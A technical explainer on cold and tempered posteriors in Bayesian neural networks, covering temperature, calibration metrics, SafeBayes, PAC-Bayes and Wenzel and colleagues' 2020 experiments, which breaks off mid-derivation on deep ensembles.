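# Cold and Tempered Posteriors and What Sharpening Does to Calibration

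## Posteriors, temperature and how calibration is measured

A Bayesian neural network predicts by averaging over many settings of its weights instead of relying on a single one. Probability theory determines how much each setting should count, but predictions often improve when researchers depart from it and concentrate the average on the settings that already counted most. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) named this the cold posterior effect in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, after finding it in an image classifier called ResNet-20. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) were still testing rival explanations in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*.

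### The posterior and the prediction

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, as Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*. Write θ for all the weights together. A classifier with K classes ends in K scores z₁, …, z_K, known as logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

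$$p(y=k \mid x,\theta)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}$$

Ordinary training searches for one θ that gives high probability to the labels in the training data D. The Bayesian approach begins instead with a prior p(θ), a probability distribution over weights that the modeller chooses before seeing any data. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood is the probability that a given θ assigns to the observed labels, which for n independent examples is a product of n factors. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior:

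$$p(\theta \mid D)\;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta)$$

To classify a new input x, the network averages the predictions of all weight settings, each with its posterior probability as its weight. The result is the posterior predictive:

$$p(y \mid x,D)=\int p(y \mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a real network, so researchers draw a finite number of weight settings from the posterior, or from a simpler distribution close to it, and average over those.

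To see why this average is the best one, imagine drawing weights from the prior, letting the resulting network generate the training labels, and repeating this an enormous number of times, keeping only the runs that reproduce the observed dataset. The share of those runs in which the new input x gets label y is exactly the posterior predictive. A forecaster who knows only the data cannot do better, on average, than to give that share as the probability of y. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) tested this on artificial data from a Gaussian process, a model of random functions, so the true prior was known. The unaltered posterior gave the best predictions on fresh data, both for numerical targets and for classes.

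The argument depends on three conditions: a correct prior, a correct likelihood and exact computation. If a network consistently predicts best with some other average, at least one of these conditions does not hold. Wenzel and colleagues organised their search for a cause around the same three possibilities.

### Raising the posterior to a power

Temperature enters as an exponent. The cold posterior at temperature T is

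$$p_{\text{cold}}(\theta \mid D)\;\propto\;\left[\,p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,\right]^{1/T},\qquad T<1$$

and the tempered posterior applies the power to the likelihood alone:

$$p_{\text{tempered}}(\theta \mid D)\;\propto\;p(D \mid \theta)^{1/T}\,p(\theta)$$

At T = 1, the cold and tempered posteriors both reduce to Bayes' rule. Above 1 the distribution flattens, and *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) calls this case "warm". Below 1 it sharpens quickly. A weight setting twice as probable as another at T = 1 is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable in the cold posterior at T = 1/10. As T approaches zero, the cold posterior concentrates on the single most probable setting (or several, if they tie), so predictions no longer average over the other settings.

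Setting T = 1/10 raises the likelihood to the tenth power. Because the likelihood is a product with one factor per example, this has the same effect on it as using a dataset with ten copies of every example. The copies add no new evidence, which is why Wenzel and colleagues describe cooling as overcounting the data.

A cold posterior also raises the prior to the power 1/T. A Gaussian prior with variance s² is proportional to exp(−θ²/(2s²)), so the power gives exp(−θ²/(2Ts²)), a Gaussian with variance Ts². A cold posterior with prior variance s² is therefore identical to a tempered posterior at the same T with prior variance Ts², a conversion that Aitchison also gives. At T = 0.01, for example, a cold posterior with prior variance 1 equals a tempered one with prior variance 0.01, whose prior standard deviation is ten times smaller. Two groups that report the same prior and temperature may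 thus have run quite different models if one used the cold form and the other the tempered form. For a heavy-tailed prior such as Student's t, the power also thins the tails, so rescaling the prior no longer converts one form into the other.

Papers use the names "cold" and "tempered" inconsistently. Even Wenzel and colleagues sometimes write "tempered" when they have cooled the prior too. The choice between the two forms often depends on the software. Variational methods fit a simple distribution to the posterior by maximising the expected log-likelihood minus a penalty for departing from the prior. Multiplying that penalty by a number below 1 produces a tempered posterior with T equal to that number.

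One might object that a likelihood raised to a power is no longer a likelihood, since the powers of the class probabilities do not sum to one. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) answers that every tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of some other model. For a classifier the rewriting takes one line. Divide each powered probability by its sum over classes, which makes it a proper likelihood, and move the sums into the prior:

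$$p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta)^{1/T}=\frac{p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta)^{1/T}}{\sum_k p(k \mid x_i,\theta)^{1/T}}\;\times\;\sum_k p(k \mid x_i,\theta)^{1/T}$$

When T is below 1, the sum on the right is largest for weights that are confident about x_i, whatever the label. The new prior therefore favours networks that give confident answers on the training inputs. The puzzle then becomes why a model with this unintended preference would predict better than the one the researchers chose.

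### A coin at two temperatures

A coin-toss example shows how temperature changes a posterior. Let θ be the probability of heads, with a uniform prior, and suppose ten tosses give 8 heads. The likelihood is θ⁸(1−θ)², and the posterior is Beta(9, 3), with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.12. At T = 0.1, the likelihood becomes θ⁸⁰(1−θ)²⁰. The cold and tempered posteriors are the same because a uniform prior stays uniform under any power. Both are Beta(81, 21), with mean 0.79 and standard deviation 0.04.

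The forecast for the next toss equals the posterior mean, which rises only from 75% to 79%. The stated uncertainty about the coin shrinks threefold, even though the data are the same ten tosses.

With an informative prior, cooling and tempering give different results. Suppose the prior is Beta(5, 5), which favours a fair coin. The ordinary posterior is then Beta(13, 7), with mean 0.65. Cooling to T = 0.1 gives Beta(121, 61), with mean 0.66, because it strengthens the prior and the data by the same factor. Tempering at the same temperature gives Beta(85, 25), with mean 0.77, because the data now count as a hundred tosses while the prior keeps its original strength. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, rely on the same contrast in linear regression with Gaussian priors, where cooling multiplies the variance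 by T and leaves the mean unchanged, while tempering shifts the mean as well.

### Weights, scores and sampled text

The coin has one unknown, and only the posterior mean affects the next forecast. In a network, the spread of the posterior matters too, because weight settings that fit the training data about equally well can give different predictions for a new input. Suppose there are two networks, A with posterior probability 0.6 and B with 0.4. For some photograph, A gives the class "cat" a probability of 0.4 and B gives it 0.9. The average is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60, so the prediction is a cat. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.1 raises the odds of A over B from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, about 58, which gives A 98% of the weight. The average drops to 0.41 and the prediction is no longer a cat. Cooling can therefore change the predicted class, which can raise or lower accuracy.

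Temperature scaling cannot do that. It divides all the output scores (logits) of a trained classifier by one number T before the softmax. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, where they write β for 1/T, that this is the same as raising each class probability to the power 1/T and renormalising. The order of the classes never changes. Applied to the averaged 0.60 above, any T below 1 pushes the probability of a cat towards 1 and any T above 1 pulls it towards one half, but "cat" stays ahead.

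Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized temperature scaling as a repair for overconfident classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They froze the network and used labelled examples it had not trained on to choose the temperature T that gave the true labels the highest probability. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 16.53% to 1.26%, and every predicted class stayed the same. The same method works for a monitor, a learned model that estimates the probability that another system's output is harmful. But it can fail on a small sample. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the classifier happens to get every held-out example right, the best-fitting T is zero, which gives every prediction a confidence of 100%.

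An overconfident classifier needs a T above 1, while the cold posterior effect is a preference for T below 1. These findings are compatible because the first T rescales the predicted class probabilities and the second rescales the posterior over weights. Averaging over a broad posterior already softens the predictions, sometimes more than the data warrant, and sharpening the posterior undoes some of that softening.

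Language models also have a temperature, T, which sharpens or flattens the probability distribution from which the model draws each token (a word or piece of a word), one at a time. Users normally set T by hand to make the text more predictable or more varied, rather than fit it to labelled data. Sharpening each token's distribution in turn is different from sharpening the distribution over whole texts, which would require summing over every possible text. Mattei and Loureiro show the difference with a two-token example. The first token is almost a coin toss. If it takes its slightly more likely value, the second token is also almost a coin toss, but if it takes the other value, the second token is nearly certain. Lowering the temperature favours the first value that leads to an uncertain second token, so over some range of temperatures the output as a whole becomes less predictable.

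Only the temperature of the posterior changes which models enter the average and how much each counts. The other two leave the weights alone.

### Noise and ignorance

Cooling made the coin look better known than it was, so it understated epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. Researchers distinguish this from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone may give each answer 50% in both cases, but only the question about the word can be settled in advance, by looking in a dictionary. For classifiers, *JUCAL* (2026) counts mislabelled examples and overlapping classes as aleatoric. What counts as aleatoric still depends on how one sets up the problem,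 since measuring an additional feature may separate two overlapping classes.

The standard formula uses entropy H, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has none. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into

$$\underbrace{H\big[\,p(y \mid x,D)\,\big]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H\big[\,p(y \mid x,\theta)\,\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(\theta;y \mid x,D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

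where the first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions and the second, the mutual information, measures how far the networks disagree. If two equally weighted networks both give 50%, the total is one bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, the average is again 50% and the total is again one bit, but now all of it is epistemic. As the posterior closes in on a single weight setting, the disagreement goes to zero. A cold posterior can therefore report almost no epistemic uncertainty about an input on which the training data had no bearing at all.

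More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it is the right kind of data. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, which qualifies the usual textbook description of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data would reduce. In Young's example, all the training inputs come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label in a second region. The formula counts the uncertainty about the second region as wholly epistemic. No number of further examples from the first region reduces this uncertainty, but one example from the second removes it entirely. The distinction matters most for inputs unlike those in the training set.

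### Scoring a prediction

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the class with the highest probability is the true one, regardless of how high that probability was. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the predictions are correct. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the predictions given a probability of 70% are correct.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence (the probability of the predicted class), take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

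$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here is the calculation for 100 predictions in three bins.

| Predictions in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The ECE is 0.065, or 6.5%. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) warns that ECE is a biased estimate of the true calibration error and depends strongly on the number of bins. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel inside a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. If half the predictions in the top bin have a confidence of 0.92 and are right 98% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and are right 92% of the time, the bin's average confidence and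 accuracy are both 95%, so it shows no gap.

Two other scores need no bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the true class. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.9 costs 0.11, a p of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a p of 0.01 costs 4.6, and there is no upper limit. The Brier score is the squared distance between forecast and outcome. *Calibration in Context* (2026) sums it over all the classes:

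$$\text{BS}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(\mathbb{1}\{y=j\}-p_j\big)^2$$

For two classes, many authors score only one of the probabilities, which halves the Brier score and caps it at 1. The figures below follow that convention. Some papers, including that of Cheng and colleagues, report the square root of the score. Both the NLL and the Brier score are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property, and a few invented classifiers show why it matters. Suppose two classes are equally common and errors fall equally on both.

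| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, confidence always 99.9% | 90% | 0.099 | 0.692 | 0.100 |
| Right 90% of the time, confidence always 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| Always gives 50% to each class | 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 |

The first classifier is accurate but badly calibrated. Its rare errors are so confident that its NLL is about the same as an uninformative classifier's, though its overconfidence barely affects its Brier score. Temperature scaling with T of about 3.1 turns the first row into the second. The third classifier is perfectly calibrated but uninformative, and no temperature changes its predictions, since 50% raised to any power and renormalised is still 50%.

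Real networks show the first pattern. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.85% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, and 16.53% for the far more accurate 110-layer ResNet. They also found that during part of a single training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse.

The useless-but-calibrated pattern has its classic case in weather forecasting. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) observes, but nobody can use the forecast to decide when to take an umbrella. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) recommends strictly proper scores for this reason. Their average also splits into parts, which *Calibration in Context* writes as

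$$\text{score}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Discrimination is how much telling cases apart lowers the Brier score, and uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast. Uncertainty is 0.25 throughout the table above. Both 90% classifiers have a discrimination of 0.16, and they differ only in miscalibration, which is 0.01 for the first and zero for the second.

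A Brier score means little without the score of a constant base-rate forecast for comparison, especially when events are rare. *PredictaBoard* (2025) points out that a constant forecast equal to the base rate q has a Brier score of q(1−q). If one case in a hundred is positive, a classifier that gives every case a 1% probability has a Brier score of 0.0099, an accuracy of 99% and an ECE of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish between cases at all.

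The last measure tests whether uncertainty is higher on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data, than on familiar ones. Researchers give each input an uncertainty score and compute the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and two OOD inputs score 0.5 and 0.9, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if its scores are useless as probabilities.

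*Position*, a 2026 paper on representing uncertainty, gathers several experiments in which aleatoric scores identified unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic ones. The paper notes that this runs against the general belief. One would expect epistemic scores to do better, since ignorance should be greatest where there were no data.

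## Before 2020: warm posteriors in statistics, cold ones in neural networks

Statisticians were raising likelihoods to powers about thirty years before the cold posterior effect was named. They mostly chose powers below 1, which means temperatures above 1. Researchers working on Bayesian neural networks later came to use temperatures far below 1, some of them by accident.

### Why a wrong model calls for a warmer posterior

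Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give a small example of the problem that warming is meant to fix. A statistician considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80%, and thinks them equally probable. The coin is in fact fair, so both hypotheses are wrong by the same amount. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses with 55 heads, the odds for 80% are 4¹⁰, about a million to one. With 45 heads, the odds for 20% are just as high. A fair coin gives a result at least this uneven in more than a third of all runs, so the statistician will often be almost certain of a hypothesis that is no better than its rival. Raising the likelihood to the power 0.1 (T = 10) cuts the odds to four to one.

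With more candidates, a bad one is more likely to win by chance. There were also older, purely mathematical reasons to use a power below 1. In 1991 Barron and Cover proved convergence theorems for a related method that hold at any power below 1 but need extra assumptions at exactly 1.

### A regression that ordinary Bayes gets wrong

The published version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), moves from coins to linear regression, one of the most common models in statistics. The model predicts y as a weighted sum of inputs plus Gaussian noise, and assumes the noise has the same variance everywhere. In the simplest experiment, the inputs are powers of a single number x, up to the fiftieth, so the model can fit very wiggly curves. A fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is drawn at random between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise around zero. On tails, both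 are exactly zero.

The right curve is therefore the flat line y = 0. The model contains it, and the prior gives it substantial probability. Only the noise assumption is wrong, because half the points have no noise. There are no outliers, since the noiseless points that cause the trouble lie exactly on the correct line.

Ordinary Bayes still overfit with 100 data points. The main experiments used 50 independent inputs, only four of which mattered, and the posterior moved to models with more and more inputs as data came in. Up to about 100 examples, its average squared error was around three times that of the best model available. It was also overconfident, since its actual squared error was larger than it predicted. It recovered with much more data, but recovery took longer with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. When the noise assumption was correct, the extra inputs did no harm.

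Bayes' rule can prefer bad curves to an available good one because their average can predict better than any single curve. Bayesian averaging is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best single model in cumulative log-loss, which is the NLL summed over the observations instead of averaged, and in this experiment it did better. Wiggly curves fit the data closely, so their noise estimates are small. At x = 0, where half the data lie, the curves agree and the averaged prediction is very narrow. Elsewhere the curves disagree, which widens it. By giving weight to individually poor curves, the average approximates the uneven noise that no single member of the model can express. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. If the model and prior were right, the chance of a lead as large as the one they saw after 90 examples would be below e⁻³⁰, about one in ten trillion.

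Someone who cares only about log-loss therefore has no reason to abandon ordinary Bayes here, as Grünwald and van Ommen say. But ordinary Bayes does increase the model's squared error and make its estimate of that error less accurate.

### How a power below 1 repairs it, and how SafeBayes finds the power

Write η for the power, so that η = 1/T, and θ̃ for the best setting in the model. Let f* be the true distribution of the data. Grünwald and van Ommen define a new model by

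$$f^{(\eta)}(x,y\mid\theta)=f^*(x,y)\left(\frac{f(y\mid x,\theta)}{f(y\mid x,\tilde\theta)}\right)^{\eta}$$

At θ = θ̃ the fraction is 1 and the new model equals the truth. Below a critical value of η, every member of the new model has total probability at most 1, so Bayes' rule applies as usual. In the posterior, f* and the denominator cancel because they do not depend on θ, which leaves the prior times the old likelihood to the power η. The tempered posterior is therefore the ordinary posterior of a model that contains the truth, so the standard convergence theorems hold for it, although learning is slower by a factor of about 1/η.

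Nobody can compute the critical η directly, since it depends on f*. The SafeBayes algorithm, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, estimates a good value from the data:

1. Take a grid of powers. The main experiments used 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2⁻⁸, which is T from 1 to 256.
2. For each power, go through the examples in order. Before each one, compute the tempered posterior from the examples that precede it.
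3. Score that posterior on the new example by the log-loss one would expect from a single setting drawn at random from it.
4. Add up the scores and keep the power with the lowest total.

The third step matters most. Suppose two equally weighted settings assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to an outcome. The average probability is 0.5, which has a log-loss of 0.69, but the average of the two separate log-losses is 1.20. Standard Bayesian methods for choosing η use the log-loss of the average, which rewards hypercompression, and they end up close to η = 1. SafeBayes uses the average of the log-losses, which is low only if most of the posterior is on settings that predict well on their own.

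On the polynomial data, SafeBayes selected η of about 0.4, or T = 2.5. Across the main experiments, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was correct and far better when the model was wrong. In this form, its grid only covers T ≥ 1, so it could not have selected a cold posterior even if one had been better.

For a fixed set of inputs and a standard Gaussian prior, the mean of the tempered posterior is the ridge regression estimate with penalty strength T. Ridge regression penalises large coefficients, so warming strengthens the regularisation. This explains why SafeBayes beat ordinary Bayes in ridge regression even when the model was correct, a result that surprised Grünwald and van Ommen. The true coefficients were much smaller than the prior implied, and the higher temperature shrank the estimates.

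It is less clear how often real data cause this kind of failure. Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen", and the effects shrink when the easy points have a little noise. However, they cite work by De Heide in which SafeBayes did substantially better than ordinary Bayes on several real datasets. They also acknowledge, in the supplementary material to the 2017 paper, that SafeBayes cannot fix some problems caused by a wrong model.

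### A loss in place of a likelihood

If the likelihood is wrong anyway, one can ask why the update needs one. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that it does not. Someone who wants to learn the median of a population would normally have to model the whole population first. But the median is just the θ with the smallest expected distance |θ − x|, so Bissiri and colleagues update with that loss directly:

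$$\pi(\theta\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\{-w\,\ell(\theta,x)\}\;\pi(\theta)$$

When the loss ℓ is the log-loss, w = 1 gives Bayes' rule and any other w gives a tempered posterior with T = 1/w.

The exponential form follows from requiring coherence, which means that updating on one observation and then another must give the same result as updating on both together. Bissiri and colleagues look for the distribution that minimises the expected loss plus a penalty for departing from the prior. They prove that, for updates to be coherent, the penalty must be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, information theory's standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The formula above is the distribution that minimises this sum.

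Coherence does not determine w. Log-loss has a natural scale because the probabilities behind it must sum to one, but other losses do not. Squared error in centimetres is 10,000 times squared error in metres, so without w the posterior would depend on the choice of unit. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to set w but don't recommend one over the others. One way is to choose w so that, before any data are seen, the expected loss from the data matches the expected loss from the prior. For squared error with a Gaussian prior, this gives w = 1/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the data around θ, which is the weight in a Gaussian likelihood. Another is to choose w so that the posterior gives 95% probability to the classical 95% confidence interval, and a third is to decide how many observations the prior should count as.

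The choice matters for anyone who wants to read the result as a probability. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) holds that the posterior keeps its probabilistic meaning only if w is calibrated against the prior. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) goes further, holding that the formula updates beliefs only when the loss is log loss, and that with any other loss it is a coherent way to pick a randomised decision rule. Such a posterior may lead to good decisions, but a 70% probability taken from it need not be anyone's degree of belief.

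### A temperature from a bound on test error

Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, reached the same formula without asking what anyone should believe. The PAC in PAC-Bayes stands for "probably approximately correct", and the aim is a guarantee about errors on new data. Let r(θ) be the share of n training examples that classifier θ gets wrong and R(θ) its expected error rate on new ones. Fix a prior π before seeing the data, and afterwards choose any distribution ρ over classifiers. For each λ above zero, with probability at least 1 − ε,

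$$\mathbb{E}_\rho R\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{1-e^{-\lambda}}\left[\mathbb{E}_\rho r+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\lambda n}\right]$$

For a given λ, the distribution that makes the right-hand side smallest is

$$\rho^*(\theta)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,e^{-\lambda n\, r(\theta)}$$

Since n r(θ) is the number of training mistakes, each further mistake multiplies a classifier's weight by e^(−λ). Catoni calls λn an inverse temperature, by analogy with statistical physics. (Catoni's own symbol for this product is λ.)

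The derivation does not use Bayes' rule. The guarantee holds for any prior chosen in advance, and λ = 1 is not special. If the log-loss replaces the error rate, the formula for ρ* becomes a tempered posterior with T = 1/λ, although Catoni's theorem covers only errors counted as 0 or 1. Bissiri and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, but object that minimising a bound does not by itself justify treating the result as a belief.

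The best λ depends on the data. In Catoni's example, one fixed classifier has a 20% error rate on 1,000 examples. At 99% confidence, the bound on its true error rate is lowest at λ = 0.234, where it is 24.02%. For a distribution over classifiers that make no training errors, the bound keeps falling as λ grows. A bound of this kind can therefore favour sharpening when the classifiers fit the training data perfectly, as large networks often can. Researchers later used PAC-Bayes as one way to explain the cold posterior effect.

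### Cooling through the KL weight

The same trade between fit and distance from the prior appears in variational inference, where the penalty for departing from the prior is again a KL divergence. With q for the simple distribution that stands in for the posterior, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\Big]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where p is the prior and κ is the weight on the KL term. Theory calls for κ = 1. To see why a smaller weight tempers the likelihood, divide the whole expression by κ, which does not move its maximum. The log-likelihood now has a factor 1/κ, and a factor in front of a logarithm is a power inside it. The expression then equals

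$$-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_\kappa\big)+\text{constant},\qquad p_\kappa(\theta)\propto p(D\mid\theta)^{1/\kappa}\,p(\theta)$$

Maximising this objective brings q as close to the tempered posterior with T = κ as q's simple form allows. In code, this cooling appears only as a reduced penalty.

The temperature can be even harder to notice in sampling methods. Stochastic gradient MCMC samples weights by taking training steps on small batches of data and adding random noise to each step. The standard deviation of the noise is proportional to √T, so a programmer who scales the noise wrongly samples at the wrong temperature, even though no line of code mentions temperature.

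Wenzel and colleagues listed eight papers that cooled their posteriors in one of these two ways. Li and colleagues (2016), Leimkuhler and colleagues (2019), Heek and Kalchbrenner (2020) and Zhang and colleagues (2020) used samplers. A different Zhang and colleagues (2018), Bae and colleagues (2018), Osawa and colleagues (2019) and Ashukha and colleagues (2020) adjusted the KL weight.

| Paper | Method | T | Origin, where Wenzel and colleagues give one |
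|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 2016 | Sampling | 1/√n | Implementation mistake |
| Leimkuhler, 2019 | Sampling | below 0.001 | |
| Heek and Kalchbrenner, 2020 | Sampling | 1/5 | Data counted five times, on account of data augmentation |
| Zhang, 2020 | Sampling | 1/√50,000 | Inadvertent at first, then studied in a revision |
| Zhang, 2018 | KL weight | 1/2 and 1/10 | |
| Bae, 2018 | KL weight | tuned, value not given | |
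| Osawa, 2019 | KL weight | 1/5 and 1/10 | A "data augmentation factor" of 5 or 10 |
| Ashukha, 2020 | KL weight | 0.00001 to 0.001 | |

The temperature 1/√50,000 is about 0.0045, equivalent to counting every example 224 times. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of each image, such as mirrored or cropped ones. Heek and Kalchbrenner's factor of five amounts to treating those copies as partly new evidence. Wenzel and colleagues call this justification approximate.

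In half of these papers, cooling was a by-product of a coding mistake or of how images were counted, which makes it less likely that the pattern reflects a shared theory or fashion. But the papers used different networks and methods, and Wenzel and colleagues picked them because they had cooled, so we can't conclude from the list that cooling was why their networks did well. It is more telling that Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1. They also point to a 2019 paper by Baldock and Marzari with a plot similar to their own curves of performance against temperature.

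## 2020: the experiments that named the cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues studied the effect of temperature directly, whereas earlier papers had cooled their posteriors while working on something else. They held the network, data and prior fixed, ran one sampler at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0001, and compared the predictions. They then looked for a flaw in their set-up that could explain the poor predictions at T = 1.

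### Ordinary training plus noise

The sampler treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape. The height of the landscape at θ is the energy

$$U(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)-\log p(\theta)$$

Probable weight settings lie in the valleys, and the cold posterior is proportional to exp(−U(θ)/T). The ball also has a momentum m, with one number for each weight. A single step works like this:

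1. Estimate the gradient (the slope of U at the current weights) from a small random batch of examples, scaled up to the size of the full training set, and push the momentum downhill.
2. Apply friction, which shrinks the old momentum slightly.
3. Add random noise to the momentum, with a standard deviation proportional to √T.
4. Move the weights in the direction of the momentum.

In symbols, with step size h, friction γ, batch gradient ∇Ũ and fresh standard normal noise R,

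$$m \leftarrow (1-h\gamma)\,m - h\,\nabla\tilde U(\theta)+\sqrt{2\gamma h T}\,R,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+h\,m$$

Friction drains energy from the ball and noise puts it back. With small enough steps, the two balance so that the ball spends time at each θ in proportion to exp(−U(θ)/T). In Wenzel and colleagues' image experiments, a full-sized step keeps 98% of the momentum and adds noise with standard deviation 0.2√T, which is 0.2 at T = 1 and 0.02 at T = 0.01. At T = 0 the noise vanishes, leaving stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a standard way to train a network.

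The sampler varies its step size in cycles because large steps distort the simulation and small steps explore too slowly. Each cycle starts with large steps, which move the weights to a new region, and then shrinks the steps to zero along a cosine curve. The sampler saves one model at the end of each cycle, when the simulation is most accurate. It also corrects for gradients being much larger in some layers than in others, using a method called preconditioning.

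### Images and film reviews

The first experiment used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and the second used a CNN-LSTM, a small text classifier that combines a convolutional layer with a recurrent one. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| | Images | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | IMDB film reviews, positive or negative |
| Training / test examples | 50,000 / 10,000 | 20,000 / 25,000 |
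| Data augmentation | Random left-right flips and crops | None |
| Prior | Standard normal on every weight | Standard normal on every weight |
| Length of run | 1,500 epochs | 500 epochs |
| Models saved | One every 50 epochs after the first 150, 27 in all | One every 25 epochs after the first 50 |
| Accuracy at T = 1 | 88.2% | 81.95% |
| Test NLL (cross-entropy) at T = 1 | 0.358 | 0.425 |
| Temperatures that predicted best | Below 0.1 | About 0.01 to 0.2 |

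Ordinary SGD reached 92.22% accuracy on the images, so the Bayesian average at T = 1 made about 50% more errors than a single SGD network. Accuracy and NLL both improved clearly once T fell below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the average beat both the T = 1 posterior and the SGD network. On the reviews, results were best within a range of temperatures and worse above or below it.

The comparison with SGD is not entirely even. The cold posterior result averages the predictions of 27 networks, while the SGD result comes from one, and averaging networks usually helps. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that other ways of building an ensemble may be more practical. The SGD image classifier also had a much stronger penalty on large weights, with a coefficient of 0.002, whereas a standard normal prior spread over 50,000 images amounts to 0.00001. For the reviews, SGD used the same prior as the sampler but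 overfitted, so they reported its best epoch on the test set, which overstates its performance. These differences don't affect the comparison between temperatures, where only T changed.

### How an average becomes underconfident

Cooling also improved the image classifier's Brier score and ECE, so in this case sharpening improved calibration. Averaging can soften predictions too much even when every network in the average is calibrated.

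Suppose two classes are equally common, and two networks each assign 90% probability to their preferred class, are right 90% of the time, and make their errors independently. Both networks are perfectly calibrated. They agree on 82% of inputs, and when they agree they are right 98.8% of the time, but their average gives the class only 90%. On the other 18%, the average is 50%, which is correct. The average is therefore underconfident, with an ECE of 7.2%. Temperature scaling at T = 0.5 raises the 90% to 98.8% and leaves the 50% unchanged, which restores perfect calibration.

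Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, proved that this happens in general. For two classes, let Y be 1 or 0 and p the predicted probability that Y = 1. They define

$$\text{DC}(p)=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-p)^2-p(1-p)\big]$$

which is the Brier score minus what it would be if the stated probabilities were right. It is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an average of two networks with equal weights,

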